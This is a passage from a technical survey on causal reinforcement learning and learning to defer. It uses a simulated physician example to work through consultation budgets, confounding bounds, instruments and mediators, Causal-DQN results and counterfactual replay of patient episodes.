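Bareinboim and colleagues extend the problem to agents that also choose which variables to observe before acting. An agent deciding whether to ask the physician what she intends to do faces a simple version of that choice, but each observation takes up her time.

### Limiting how often the agent asks

In 2022, Zhang and Bareinboim designed a hybrid agent for this situation. At the start of each visit, a switch puts the agent in consulting mode, where it asks what the physician intends to do and can use the answer, or in autonomous mode, where it decides from the state alone. The switch must use only what the agent knows before it asks, so the agent cannot skip a consultation because of what the physician's answer would have been.

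The planning problem extends the linear program for the consulting agent. Its unknowns are now φ(s, x', x, a), the discounted number of times that the state is s, the physician intends x', the agent does x and the mode is a. The limit on consultations is

Σ φ(s, x', x, consult) ≤ δ Σ φ(s, x', x, a)

with sums over all the variables, including both modes on the right. A cap of δ = 0.1 therefore allows the agent to consult at 10 per cent of visits on average, with earlier visits counting for more. It isn't a strict limit on any one day or any one patient.

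The program needs two more constraints, because the enlarged state contains the intention whether or not the agent has asked for it. In each state s, these two ratios must be the same for every intention x':

φ(s, x', x, alone) / Σ_z φ(s, x', z, alone)

Σ_x φ(s, x', x, consult) / Σ_{x, a} φ(s, x', x, a)

The first ratio is the probability of choosing x in autonomous mode, and the second is the probability of consulting. If either depended on x', the agent would be using the human's answer before receiving it.

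These constraints equate ratios of unknowns, and clearing the fractions produces products of unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. Zhang and Bareinboim also describe it as non-convex, which means that the average of two permitted solutions may not be permitted. Suppose one autonomous plan gives everyone the drug and leads mostly to visits where the physician intends to give it. Another gives no one the drug and leads mostly to visits where she intends to withhold it. Neither plan uses her intention, but averaging their visit counts produces a plan in which the drug goes mainly to the patients she would treat, and no agent could carry that out without asking her. Solvers for linear programs rely on such averages being valid, so Zhang and Bareinboim use slower methods for polynomial programs.

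But in an MDPUC, a designer can avoid this difficulty. The hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step, so the agent cannot change how often the physician intends each action in a given state. The number of visits with state s and intention x' is always P(x' | s) times the number of visits with state s. The designer therefore only needs to require that φ(s, x', x, alone) / P(x' | s) and Σ_x φ(s, x', x, consult) / P(x' | s) each have the same value for every x'. Because the denominators are known, these constraints are linear, and an ordinary solver can find the best hybrid policy.

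Zhang and Bareinboim tested the hybrid agent on the physician example:

| Cap on consulting | Cumulative reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never consults | 12,162 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 13,023 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15,580 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 18,736 | 88% |
| Always consults | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is almost proportional to how often the agent consults. In the simulation, the agent consulted at about 12 per cent of visits with the cap at 0.1 and about 88 per cent with the cap at 0.9. These rates match the gains even more closely than the caps do.

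The line is straight because a consultation is worth nearly the same in both states. In the published tables, consulting raises the immediate reward by 0.30 in either state. After allowing for the effect on the next level, a consultation is worth about 0.29 at a low level and 0.27 at a high one. An agent that asked at random visits would therefore do nearly as well as one that chose its visits carefully. The experiment tests how much to ask but hardly tests when to ask, which is all the switch decides.

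### A version in which timing matters

A small change to the example makes the timing of consultation important. Suppose that every patient with a low level has a 0.80 chance of a healthy score, with or without the drug and regardless of mood and wealth. The high-level rewards, the physician's rule and the effects of treatment on the next level stay the same. Knowing the physician's intention is now useless at a low level, but at a high level it still raises the chance of a healthy score from 0.45 to 0.75.

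An agent acting alone withholds the drug at a low level and gives it at a high one. Starting from a low level with γ = 0.99, this is worth 76.2. An agent that also consults at every high level, and reverses the physician there, is worth 79.2. These are hand calculations for agents with a limited number of consultations:

| Cap on consulting | Value if it asks only at high levels | Value if it asks at random visits |
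|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| 0.5 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

High levels account for only about 15 per cent of the discounted visits, so any cap above 0.15 gives the full benefit. At a cap of 0.1, an agent that chooses well when to ask gains almost nine times as much as one that asks at random. In a case like this one, a hospital could free the physician from about 85 per cent of her visits without worse results, though a hospital that saw only the published experiment might conclude that good results require her at nearly every visit.

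If the hospital can put a price c on a consultation, measured in units of reward, it doesn't need a cap. The value of a state before the agent decides whether to ask is then

W(s) = max { max_x Q(s, x), Σ_{x'} P(x' | s) max_x Q(s, x', x) − c }

The first term in the braces is for acting alone, with Q(s, x) averaged over the physician's intentions, and the second is for consulting. In the modified example, a consultation at a high level is worth about 0.20 of a healthy score, so the agent should consult there if the physician's time is worth less than that. At a low level, the agent should never give up any of that score to consult.

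The limit on consulting can also change what the agent does when it acts alone. Suppose that the drug raises the chance of a healthy score at a low level from 0.80 to 0.85, but also raises the chance of a high level at the next visit by 0.2. If the agent can consult the physician at every high level, high levels are only slightly worse than low ones, and it should give the drug. If it can never consult her, high levels are much worse, and it should withhold the drug. A designer who chose the treatments first and then added a rule for when to consult the physician would miss this effect.

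### Learning to defer

Most machine-learning research on dividing work between a model and an expert is called learning to defer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model answers the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a human. The model may defer when its confidence falls below a threshold, or a separately trained model may decide who gets each case. The share of cases the model keeps is its coverage, so at 90 per cent coverage the expert receives one case in ten.

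The standard objective is to make as few errors as possible as a team:

minimise E[ 1{model keeps the case} × model's error + 1{model defers} × expert's error ]

sometimes with an added charge for each deferral. The model does not have to be worse than the expert overall, only on the cases that it passes on.

This hands each deferred case over completely. The expert's answer is final, so the model cannot use it as evidence and then do something else. Such a system could leave out the simulated physician, but it could never discover that the best policy is to do the opposite of what she chooses. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an arrangement that combines the two judgements, in which the model advises and the human makes every decision. Suppose the chance of a positive case never falls when either the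 human or the model becomes more confident of one. The best rule is then to act if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the human's confidence. Like the consulting agent, the human treats the other party's view as evidence rather than as the final answer.

The standard objective also assumes that the expert's accuracy does not depend on which cases the model passes on. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 226 people, who each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants who received mostly one kind of galaxy were less accurate on that kind than those who received a more even mixture, probably because a long run of the same answer made them doubt their judgement. Real systems can produce such runs. On a set of chest X-rays in which about 3 per cent of the training images belonged to the rarer class, three standard methods with a coverage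 of 90 per cent deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the rarer class.

A hybrid agent could have the same problem. In the modified physician example, the physician would see only patients with high levels, but the estimates of her intentions would come from when she saw all patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) argues that designers should estimate the causal effect of introducing deferral on a system's performance, which the combined system's accuracy alone does not show.

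Sequential versions account for how deferring now affects later cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) uses an MDP whose state includes the expert's accumulated workload and the features of the current case. The expert's accuracy follows a fatigue curve, and the method maximises the team's accuracy subject to a limit on human involvement. It did better than earlier methods at every coverage where the work was shared. Like the hybrid agent, it has a budget, but here deferring affects later cases by tiring the expert, while in the hospital a decision changes the patient's next level. An agent in a real hospital would need to account for both effects, because a physician consulted many times in the morning may not have the same decision rule in the afternoon.

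### Deferring when past outcomes are confounded

The galaxies and X-rays have a convenient property, which is that the right answer doesn't depend on who gives it or what they say. A researcher can therefore score the model and the expert on the same case. With treatments, the records contain only the outcome of the treatment that the expert chose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, write the value of a policy π that can treat, not treat or defer as

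V(π) = E[ 1{π acts} Y_{π(s)} + 1{π defers} Y ]

where s stands for the recorded features and Y is the outcome of the expert's own decision. If the same expert is still available and decides as before, the records show the second part directly. Hidden confounders affect only the first part, the outcomes of acting.

A model that ignores this problem will be biased toward acting alone. It estimates the value of each action by the average recorded outcome among patients who received it. The expert's overall average is a weighted mean of those averages, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Given enough data, deferring will therefore never look strictly better than acting in any state. At the North hospital, the records show a success rate of 0.80 with the drug and 0.70 for the physician overall, so the model would give everyone the drug without consulting her, and the actual success rate would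 be 0.60. If the physician were better at choosing the right patients for the drug, its recorded success rate would be higher, and replacing her would appear even more justified.

Li and colleagues respond by calculating a range for each action's average outcome in place of a single estimate. The width of the ranges depends on Λ, an assumed limit on how strongly hidden factors can shift the odds of treatment. Their method then works in three steps:

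1. Set the target probability of deferring equal to the length of the overlap between the two ranges, divided by the length that the ranges cover together.
2. Set the target probabilities of the two actions by comparing the midpoints of their ranges, with less extreme probabilities when the ranges are wide.
3. Train a model to reproduce these targets from the patient's recorded features, and choose whichever of the three options has the highest figure.

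In their example, the outcome lies between 5 and 15 without treatment and between 8 and 18 with it. The ranges overlap from 8 to 15 and together span 5 to 18, so the deferral figure is 7/13, or 0.54. The midpoints are 10 and 13, which give 0.39 for not treating and 0.61 for treating. A model that matched these targets exactly would treat the patient, since 0.61 is the highest of the three figures, even though the ranges overlap substantially. The figures for the two actions add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5, and the model defers only when the overlap exceeds half of the span.

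In simulations, this method came closer to the best possible policy than earlier methods at nearly every assumed strength of confounding. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to stable targets. They contrast their method with the one in Ghoummaid and Shalit's *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), where the cost of deferring depends on the individual patient's outcome. In the same example, that cost is −12 if the expert's patient has an outcome of 17 and −4 if the outcome is 9. The cost is noisy for a single patient, but the average of those outcomes over many patients equals the value of deferring. The newer target removes the noise by leaving out the expert's performance.

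The physician example shows how deferral can go wrong. At a low level, she gives the drug to half of the patients, and her records show a success rate of 0.25 with either treatment. The two ranges are therefore identical, so they overlap completely and the deferral figure is 1. The same happens at a high level. A model trained on these targets would defer to the physician on every patient, even though her decisions are much worse than random choices.

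Other rules that defer when the effect is uncertain can make the same mistake. *B-Learner* (2023), for instance, recommends a treatment only if the range of possible effects excludes zero, so it would not recommend one here, where the range is centred on zero. Gao and Yin, in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, guard against the worst case instead, and Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2025), in *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes*, use the clinician's intention when the data give only a range for the effect. Uncertainty about the treatment is a good reason to defer only if the expert both knows more and uses that knowledge well. The three-arm trial can check this for the simulated physician, and it would show that she does worse than either giving everyone the drug or giving it to no one.

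## Deciding from past records alone

Some hospitals can neither run a trial nor interrupt their physicians to ask what they intend to do, and have only records of what the physicians did. These records give the value of leaving the physician in charge, but they do not determine how well an agent would do by overruling the physician, however many visits they cover.

### The missing cases

To decide whether to overrule, the agent needs E[Y_x | s, x'] for an action x other than the intended x', and the records contain no such cases. The simulated physician treats half of her patients at a low corticosteroid level, and her success rate there is 0.25 with either treatment. The average result of giving everyone the drug is therefore

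E[Y_drug | low] = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × q

where q is the drug's success rate among the patients she would not have treated. The records put no limit on q. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the average lies between 0.125 and 0.625, and the same holds for withholding the drug. The true average is 0.55. But q is also the value of overruling her when she intends to withhold the drug, and for that the records give only the range from 0 to 1. The true value is 0.85.

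Recording more visits would make the estimate of 0.25 more precise but wouldn't narrow either range. A hospital where q is 0 would produce the same records as one where q is 1, even though reversing the physician would always fail in the first and always succeed in the second. Over the long run, with a discount factor of 0.99, we can calculate from the records that deferring has a value of 22.4, but always reversing her could have any value from 0 to 100.

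If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the range for a fixed action has width 1 − P(x | s), so it is narrowest for the actions the human takes most often. With two actions, the range for the difference between them always has width 1 and includes zero, so without further assumptions the records can never establish which action is better on average.

### Limiting the influence of the hidden factor

One way to narrow the ranges is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence the human's choice. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a limit Γ on the odds of each action, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). For every value u of the hidden factor,

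1/Γ ≤ (odds of x given s and u) / (odds of x given s) ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. With Γ = 2, if a physician gives the drug half the time overall, they give it with a probability between one third and two thirds for any combination of mood and wealth. Li and colleagues use the same model in their method for learning to defer, and call the limit Λ.

With two actions, Bayes' rule turns this limit into a statement about the missing cases:

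E[Y_x | s, x'] = E[wY | s, x]

where the weights w lie between 1/Γ and Γ and average 1. In other words, the patients whom the agent would overrule resemble the recorded patients who received x, except that some types of patient are up to Γ times as common or as rare. To find the lowest possible result, an analyst gives the healthy visits as little weight as the limit allows. With Γ = 2, each counts half, and the physician's 0.25 falls to 0.125. For the highest, each counts double, which gives 0.5.

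These are the ranges for a low level, calculated by hand:

| Γ | Same treatment for everyone | Overruling the physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.188 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.138 to 0.588 | 0.025 to 0.925 |
| No limit | 0.125 to 0.625 | 0 to 1 |

The ranges first include the true values, 0.55 and 0.85, at Γ = 5. No finite Γ describes this physician, because her mood and wealth information completely determines her decision, but the ranges can still include the true values because her patients' outcomes are less extreme than the worst case. A designer who chose Γ = 2 because it seemed cautious would get ranges that exclude them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises practitioners to trust an evaluation if its range is narrow and to collect more data if it is wide. This advice is sound only if they have good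 reasons for their choice of Γ, since a small enough Γ makes any range narrow.

Bruns-Smith raises Γ until the worst-case value of a new policy falls to the value of the current one, which avoids having to choose a single Γ. A new policy that stays ahead at a high Γ is a safer choice than one that loses its lead at Γ = 1.2. In four small benchmark problems, using a method that relied only on the limit set by Γ, the new policy lost its lead at Γ = 6 in one problem and below 3 in the other three.

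A second method did much better. It also uses a number Δ to limit how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of each next state. In addition, it requires the human's action probabilities to add up to 1 for every value of the hidden factor. In two of the problems, the new policy stayed ahead at every combination of Γ and Δ tested, up to 10 for each. In a third, it stayed ahead at every Γ tested as long as Δ was 2. Setting Δ requires expert knowledge of the system, such as how much a patient's mood could plausibly change next month's hormone level.

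Some of the apparent uncertainty in a range can also come from the method used to calculate it. A range is called sharp if it is the narrowest one that the data and the assumptions permit. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives sharp bounds for learning a policy for single decisions, and notes that Bruns-Smith and Zhou's method for repeated decisions does not give sharp bounds when there are more than two actions.

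### Why lasting confounders make the ranges wider

Bruns-Smith compares two methods from 2020 that reached very different conclusions. Kallus and Zhou obtained useful bounds for endless sequences of decisions, while Namkoong and colleagues obtained them only when confounding was limited to a single step. The results differ mainly because Kallus and Zhou assumed a memoryless confounder and Namkoong and colleagues did not.

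If the confounder is memoryless, every visit at a low level is an independent example of the same situation, even across patients. To predict the tenth score of a patient who always gets the drug, an analyst can use any recorded visit with the drug at the same level. If the confounder lasts, it links earlier treatments and results to the tenth score, so the analyst needs patients who received all ten doses. If the physician treats half of the patients at each visit, regardless of earlier treatment, only one patient in 1,024 receives all ten. With no assumption about the strength of confounding, the range for the tenth score then has width 0.999, compared with 0.5 at any given level for a memoryless confounder.

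A limit on Γ helps less when the confounder persists over time, because the corrections multiply. For an action taken half of the time and Γ = 2, Bruns-Smith's formula allows a correction factor between 0.75 and 1.5 at one visit. Over ten visits, the product can range from about 0.06 to 58. With a memoryless confounder, the analyst can correct the averages for each state separately before putting them into the Bellman equation.

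Bruns-Smith compared the resulting lower bounds on the value of a new policy, using the true strength of confounding in each problem:

| Problem | Estimate that ignores confounding | Lower bound if the confounder may last | Lower bound if it is memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Grid world | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

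Only the first step was confounded, so the comparison favours the method that allows lasting confounders, but its bounds are still far lower. Part of the gap comes from how the two methods measure confounding. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds between any two values of the hidden factor, so their limit is roughly the square of Bruns-Smith's. When Bruns-Smith set both methods' limits to the same number, the bounds for the first two problems improved, but those for mountain car and the grid world remained unusable.

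The narrow ranges therefore depend on an assumption that Bruns-Smith considers unreasonable for much of medicine, where hidden factors such as poverty or undocumented chronic illness persist. The assumption is more reasonable for unrecorded oil shocks in a model of monetary policy. If the hidden factor never changes for a given patient, the clustering method of Kausik and colleagues may be a better choice, provided the histories are long enough to separate the clusters.

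### Instruments, mediators and proxies

Some records contain an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the action and can partly substitute for an experiment. The reminder on the physician's computer would be an instrument if the computer had displayed it at randomly chosen visits.

An instrument could distinguish the North and South hospitals, whose ordinary records are identical. Suppose the reminder leads the physician to treat an extra 20 per cent of all patients and never leads her to withhold the drug, and that these extra patients are typical of those she would otherwise not treat. At South, the drug raises their chance of a healthy score from 0.60 to 0.70, so the hospital's overall success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.72. At North, it lowers their chance from 0.60 to 0.40, and the overall rate falls from 0.70 to 0.66. Dividing the change in the success rate by the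 change in the treatment rate gives the effect of overruling the physician when she intends to withhold the drug, which is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 at South and −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20 at North.

The method fails if the computer shows the reminder more often for sicker patients, or if the reminder also prompts extra monitoring. It gives the effect only for patients whose treatment the reminder changed, who may not be typical. If the reminder changes few decisions, the division magnifies any error. Many records contain no instrument, which is why Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Causal Reinforcement Learning with Mediators for Confounded Offline Data*, rejected an existing instrumental method for their ride-hailing records.

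They instead used a mediator, a variable through which the action has its whole effect. In the hospital, this could be the drug the patient receives after the physician's order. Suppose the pharmacy mistakenly delivers the opposite of what she ordered at one visit in twenty, regardless of the patient. The records then include visits where her order was overruled by accident. At a low level, the simulated physician's patients would have healthy scores at 85 per cent of the visits with a mistake and 25 per cent of the others, so the hospital could discover that the opposite of her order works better.

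The general calculation is Pearl's front-door formula. With m for the mediator and z for the human's recorded action, it is

P(y | s, do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | s, x) Σ_z P(z | s) P(y | s, z, m)

The first factor is the effect of the action on the mediator. The inner sum is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, calculated separately for each recorded action because patients with different recorded actions differ in their unobserved confounders.

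*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends this formula to repeated decisions and adds confidence intervals. In its main example, a ride-hailing platform decides whether to recommend a discount programme to a customer. Staff sometimes override the automated policy during storms or concerts, but the data don't include these events. The mediator is the final discount on the ride, which also depends on the platform's other promotions. In a simulation with hidden confounders, a standard estimator stayed biased even as the amount of data grew, while the paper's estimator approached the true value.

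The formula requires two strict assumptions, that the action affects the outcome only through the mediator and that the hidden factor does not affect the mediator. If a prescription also reassures the patient, the first assumption fails, and the formula captures only the part of the effect that passes through the drug. The second fails if a nurse notices the patient's mood and corrects the order. Wang and colleagues also use a lower bound on the mediator's probabilities so that the agent avoids actions that are too rare in the records to provide much evidence.

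Proxies are noisy measurements of the hidden factor. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of using an index of a patient's other illnesses as a proxy for frailty. Adjusting for one noisy proxy usually removes only part of the bias, so proxy methods combine at least two measurements with unrelated errors and solve for the hidden factor's effect. The proxies must vary enough to distinguish the hidden factor's possible values.

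Even perfect records of mood and wealth would not reveal the value of overruling the simulated physician, because she always gives the same treatment to patients with the same level, mood and wealth. Recording what a human sees is enough only if the human sometimes treats similar cases differently.

Most research on these approaches also addresses a narrower problem than the hospital's. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) notes that most existing methods evaluate a given policy and do not search for the best one.

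### Learning from the worst case

A learner can search for a good policy without a limit on confounding by assuming the worst about everything that the records omit. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mingxuan Li, Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim apply this idea to the Bellman equation for an agent acting alone. If a is the lowest possible reward, and R̃ and T̃ are the rewards and transition probabilities in the records, then the lower bound on the value of action x is

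Q_low(s, x) = P(x | s) { R̃(s, x) + γ Σ_{s'} T̃(s, x, s') V_low(s') } + (1 − P(x | s)) { a + γ min_{s'} V_low(s') }

where V_low(s) is the largest Q_low(s, x) in state s. The first part covers the cases in which the human chose x, where the records are right. In all other cases, the equation assumes the lowest reward and the worst next state.

For the simulated physician, a hand calculation gives a lower bound of 9.6 on the value from a low starting level. The policy that gives this bound is also the best one for an agent acting alone, and its true value is 53.9. This example is easy, since a planner that wrongly treated the records as trial data would choose the same policy. Using the best case instead of the worst gives an upper bound of 62.2. The best consulting policy has a value of 82.4, which can exceed this bound because the bound applies only to agents that do not hear the physician's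 intention.

The guarantee of 9.6 is lower than the 22.4 the hospital gets by leaving the physician in charge. In any problem, the lower bound can never exceed the value of the human's own policy, because for each choice other than x, the equation replaces the human's recorded reward and next state with the worst ones possible. The method can find a policy that beats the human, but it cannot prove this from the records.

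For large problems, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim built the equation into a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from images. At each recorded step, the network learns the usual target for the action the demonstrator took and the worst-case target for every other action. They tested this "Causal-DQN" on twelve Atari games in which a strong demonstrator sees the whole screen and the learner sees only part of it. In *Pong*, for example, the learner cannot see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. This makes centre shots look better in the records than they are, but Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners.

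Average scores after a million steps, for five of the games and for all twelve, were:

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN from its own play | DQN from the demonstrator's play | The same, with memory | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 486 | 7,327 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 484 | 27,414 |
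| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 165 | 980 |
| Mean of all twelve, relative to the demonstrator | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen, such as the score, which the mask hid from the learner.

These large differences are weaker evidence about hospitals than they look. The standard DQN that learned from its own play usually began to improve after about three million steps, so the short training time explains part of its failure. Causal-DQN received new demonstrations throughout training rather than working from a fixed set of records. The theory assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step, yet an opponent's position in *Pong* hardly changes from one frame to the next. The method also applies the worst-case target to every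 action the demonstrator did not take, so it favours whatever the demonstrator usually does, which helps when the demonstrator plays well. None of the three baselines simply imitates the demonstrator, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of imitation from that of the causal bound.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the upper bound for a different purpose. Their agent can practise in its environment, and past records only help it learn faster. They add a bonus to the reward y at each step:

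y' = y + γφ(s') − φ(s)

where φ(s) is the upper bound on the value of state s. The bonus encourages the agent to move towards states that might be valuable. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel except for a term that the agent's choices do not affect, so the best policy stays the same even if the bound is badly wrong.

They tested the method on 18 versions of six simulated robot tasks, removing one or more measurements, such as a joint's angle, from what the agent could observe. The scores are relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with the same measurements missing. The last column averages the middle half of the scores:

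| Method | Mean | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC without a bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bonus from conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bonus from T-REX, which infers a reward from demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SAC with memory | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Bonus from the causal upper bound | 1.29 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The causal bonus was the most reliable choice. When a one-legged hopping robot could not observe the angle of its thigh joint, the bonus raised its score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with all its measurements. But the agent with memory had a much higher mean score because it did far better on a few tasks. When a running robot could not observe the angle of its front tip, memory raised the score from 2,013 to 7,957, while the causal bonus raised it only to 2,055. A joint's angle depends on its angle a moment earlier,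 so an agent with memory can partly work out the missing angle, as the theory of lasting confounders predicts. In more complex tasks, the agent with memory usually did worse than plain SAC.

Juliani and colleagues also had to approximate the upper bound. For example, they replaced the maximum over actions with an average over the demonstrator's actions, which assumes that the demonstrator is competent. A misleading bonus makes their agent waste practice time, but a hospital that used the same approximation to choose treatments directly would have no later practice in which to correct the mistake.

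### When the records justify overruling

A designer who has to choose a policy from records can turn the ranges into a rule for deferring. After the human states an intention x', the agent does something else only if

lowest possible E[Y_x | s, x'] > E[Y | s, x']

The right-hand side is the value of the human's own action, which is taken directly from the records. For repeated decisions, long-run values replace the immediate rewards. Without a limit on confounding, the left-hand side is the lowest possible reward, so the agent always defers.

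With a limit, the decision can depend on the value chosen for Γ. At both North and South, 80 per cent of treated patients and 60 per cent of untreated patients in the records were healthy. Suppose the physician intends to withhold the drug. Up to Γ = 4, the lowest possible success rate for giving it is 1 − 0.2Γ, because unhealthy scores, found in 20 per cent of treated patients, could be Γ times as common if the drug were given to the patients she would not treat. This rate exceeds the 0.60 for untreated patients if Γ is below 2.

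| Assumed limit | When she intends to withhold the drug | Success rate at South | Success rate at North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1.5 | Overrule her and give it | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Γ = 3 | Defer | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A limit of 1.5 gives the best result at South but makes results at North worse than they were under the physician. A limit of 3 is safe at both, but at South it gives a result 0.05 per visit worse than a limit of 1.5 does. The records do not show which limit is right.

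*B-Learner* defers whenever the range for the treatment's effect includes zero, a rule taken from Jesson and colleagues' *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021). Their range allows for hidden confounding and for patients unlike any in the data. They tested the rule on data from an infant health programme with simulated outcomes, after hiding one of the recorded factors, and found that the error rate of the recommendations fell as the system deferred more often. *B-Learner* repeats this test with a different method of calculating the ranges. The test measures how often the recommendations are wrong at each rate of deferral, but not how well an expert would treat the patients the system refers to them.

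Gao and Yin search for the deferral policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the patient weights that the sensitivity limit allows. Li and colleagues object that such weights can be unstable because a few unusual patients may dominate the result.

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) estimates the value of deferring from the recorded outcome, as Li and colleagues do, and evaluates each policy on patients left out of its training data. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021), the system compares deferring now with letting the model act and possibly deferring later. It defers now if the probability that this is better by more than a penalty c exceeds a threshold τ, so a higher c makes it defer less often. This comparison means the system can hand over a patient before the model's decisions do visible harm.

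The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they defer too often. Li and colleagues describe the treatments chosen by such methods as overly conservative. A rule designed for the worst hidden factor in every state guards against a combination that may be very unlikely, and this caution harms patients when the human's treatment is worse than the agent's.

Defenders of these rules can reply that the designer should calibrate Γ and need not accept the worst case. One common method is to hide a recorded factor and measure how much it shifts the odds of treatment. Suppose the physician at South gives the drug to 60 per cent of older patients and 40 per cent of younger ones. Her overall rate is 50 per cent, so age shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. If clinicians believe that nothing unrecorded influences her more than age does, they can set Γ at 1.5, and the agent will correctly overrule her.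 Designers can also report how the conclusion depends on Γ. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy that "improves survival by 2–8% under plausible confounding", and recommends acting only when the lower figure passes a threshold.

Calibration is still an argument by analogy, and at North the same reasoning would lead the agent to overrule a physician it should follow. It would also fail badly for the simulated physician, because at each corticosteroid level she treats half of her patients. Hiding the level would therefore suggest that Γ is 1, although mood and wealth completely determine her decisions.

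No choice of Γ would make the rule work for her, though. The range for overruling her always includes the recorded success rate of the other treatment. At a low level that rate is 0.25, the same as her own, so the lower end of the range can never be above 0.25. In general, the rule overrules a human only if the other action has the better record. It can correct a physician like the one at South, who is too reluctant to use a good drug, but it cannot detect one who gives each treatment to the wrong patients.

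## Asking what deferring would have changed in a past episode

Suppose the patient's corticosteroid level is low and the physician intends to withhold the drug, but the agent overrules the physician and gives it. The result is bad, with a health score of 0. The patient's family asks whether deferring to the physician would have prevented this.

Before the visit, the agent faced a forward-looking question: given what the physician is about to do, which treatment is best? Among patients with that level and that intention, 85 per cent are healthy with the drug and 25 per cent without it, so overruling her was the right decision. The family's question is retrospective, because it also takes the outcome into account. With x for giving the drug and x' for withholding it, the family wants to know

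P(Y_{x'} = 1 | s, x', Y_x = 0)

which is the chance that deferring would have worked, among patients for whom overruling failed. As Oberst and Sontag (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, malpractice law already asks questions like this. Under its "but for" test, a claimant must show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

The outcome matters because it is evidence about the patient that an average over all patients would miss. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, imagine a court case in which an insurer wrongly refused to pay for a woman's breast-cancer scans and she later died. In their model, invasive cancer kills within one period with probability 0.15 if nobody has diagnosed it, but only 0.01 if doctors are treating it. A woman who died just after her treatment began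 therefore probably had an aggressive cancer, which makes it less likely that earlier scans would have saved her.

No experiment can measure the retrospective probability directly, because the same visit would have to produce two scores, so an auditor has to calculate it from a model.

### Replaying an episode

The auditor applies the three steps for computing a counterfactual to a whole episode. Let the next state be S_{t+1} = f(S_t, X_t, U_t), where U_t now stands for all the randomness in that step. The auditor infers which values of U_t could have produced each recorded transition, replaces the agent's policy with an alternative, such as always deferring, and replays the episode from its first state with the inferred values.

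The replay matches the record until the new policy takes a different action. After that, it may pass through states that the patient never entered, but the random factors stay the same as in the original episode.

Oberst and Sontag give an easy example to work by hand, a single transition with four possible next states. The recorded action leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the alternative action with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The patient went to state 2.

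Suppose that U is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the model divides this interval among the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Under the recorded action, state 2 covers 0.25 to 0.50. The patient went to state 2, so U must lie in that range. Under the alternative action, state 2 covers 0 to 0.25 and state 3 covers 0.25 to 0.50, so the patient would certainly have gone to state 3.

Now suppose the model divides the interval in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. U still lies between 0.25 and 0.50, but under the alternative action state 4 now occupies 0.25 to 0.75, so the patient would certainly have gone to state 4. If state 3 is recovery and state 4 is death, the alternative action would have saved the patient according to the first model and killed the patient according to this one. Both models have the same transition probabilities for both actions, so no records or trials could show which is right.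 An MDP contains only those probabilities, so it doesn't determine the answer either.

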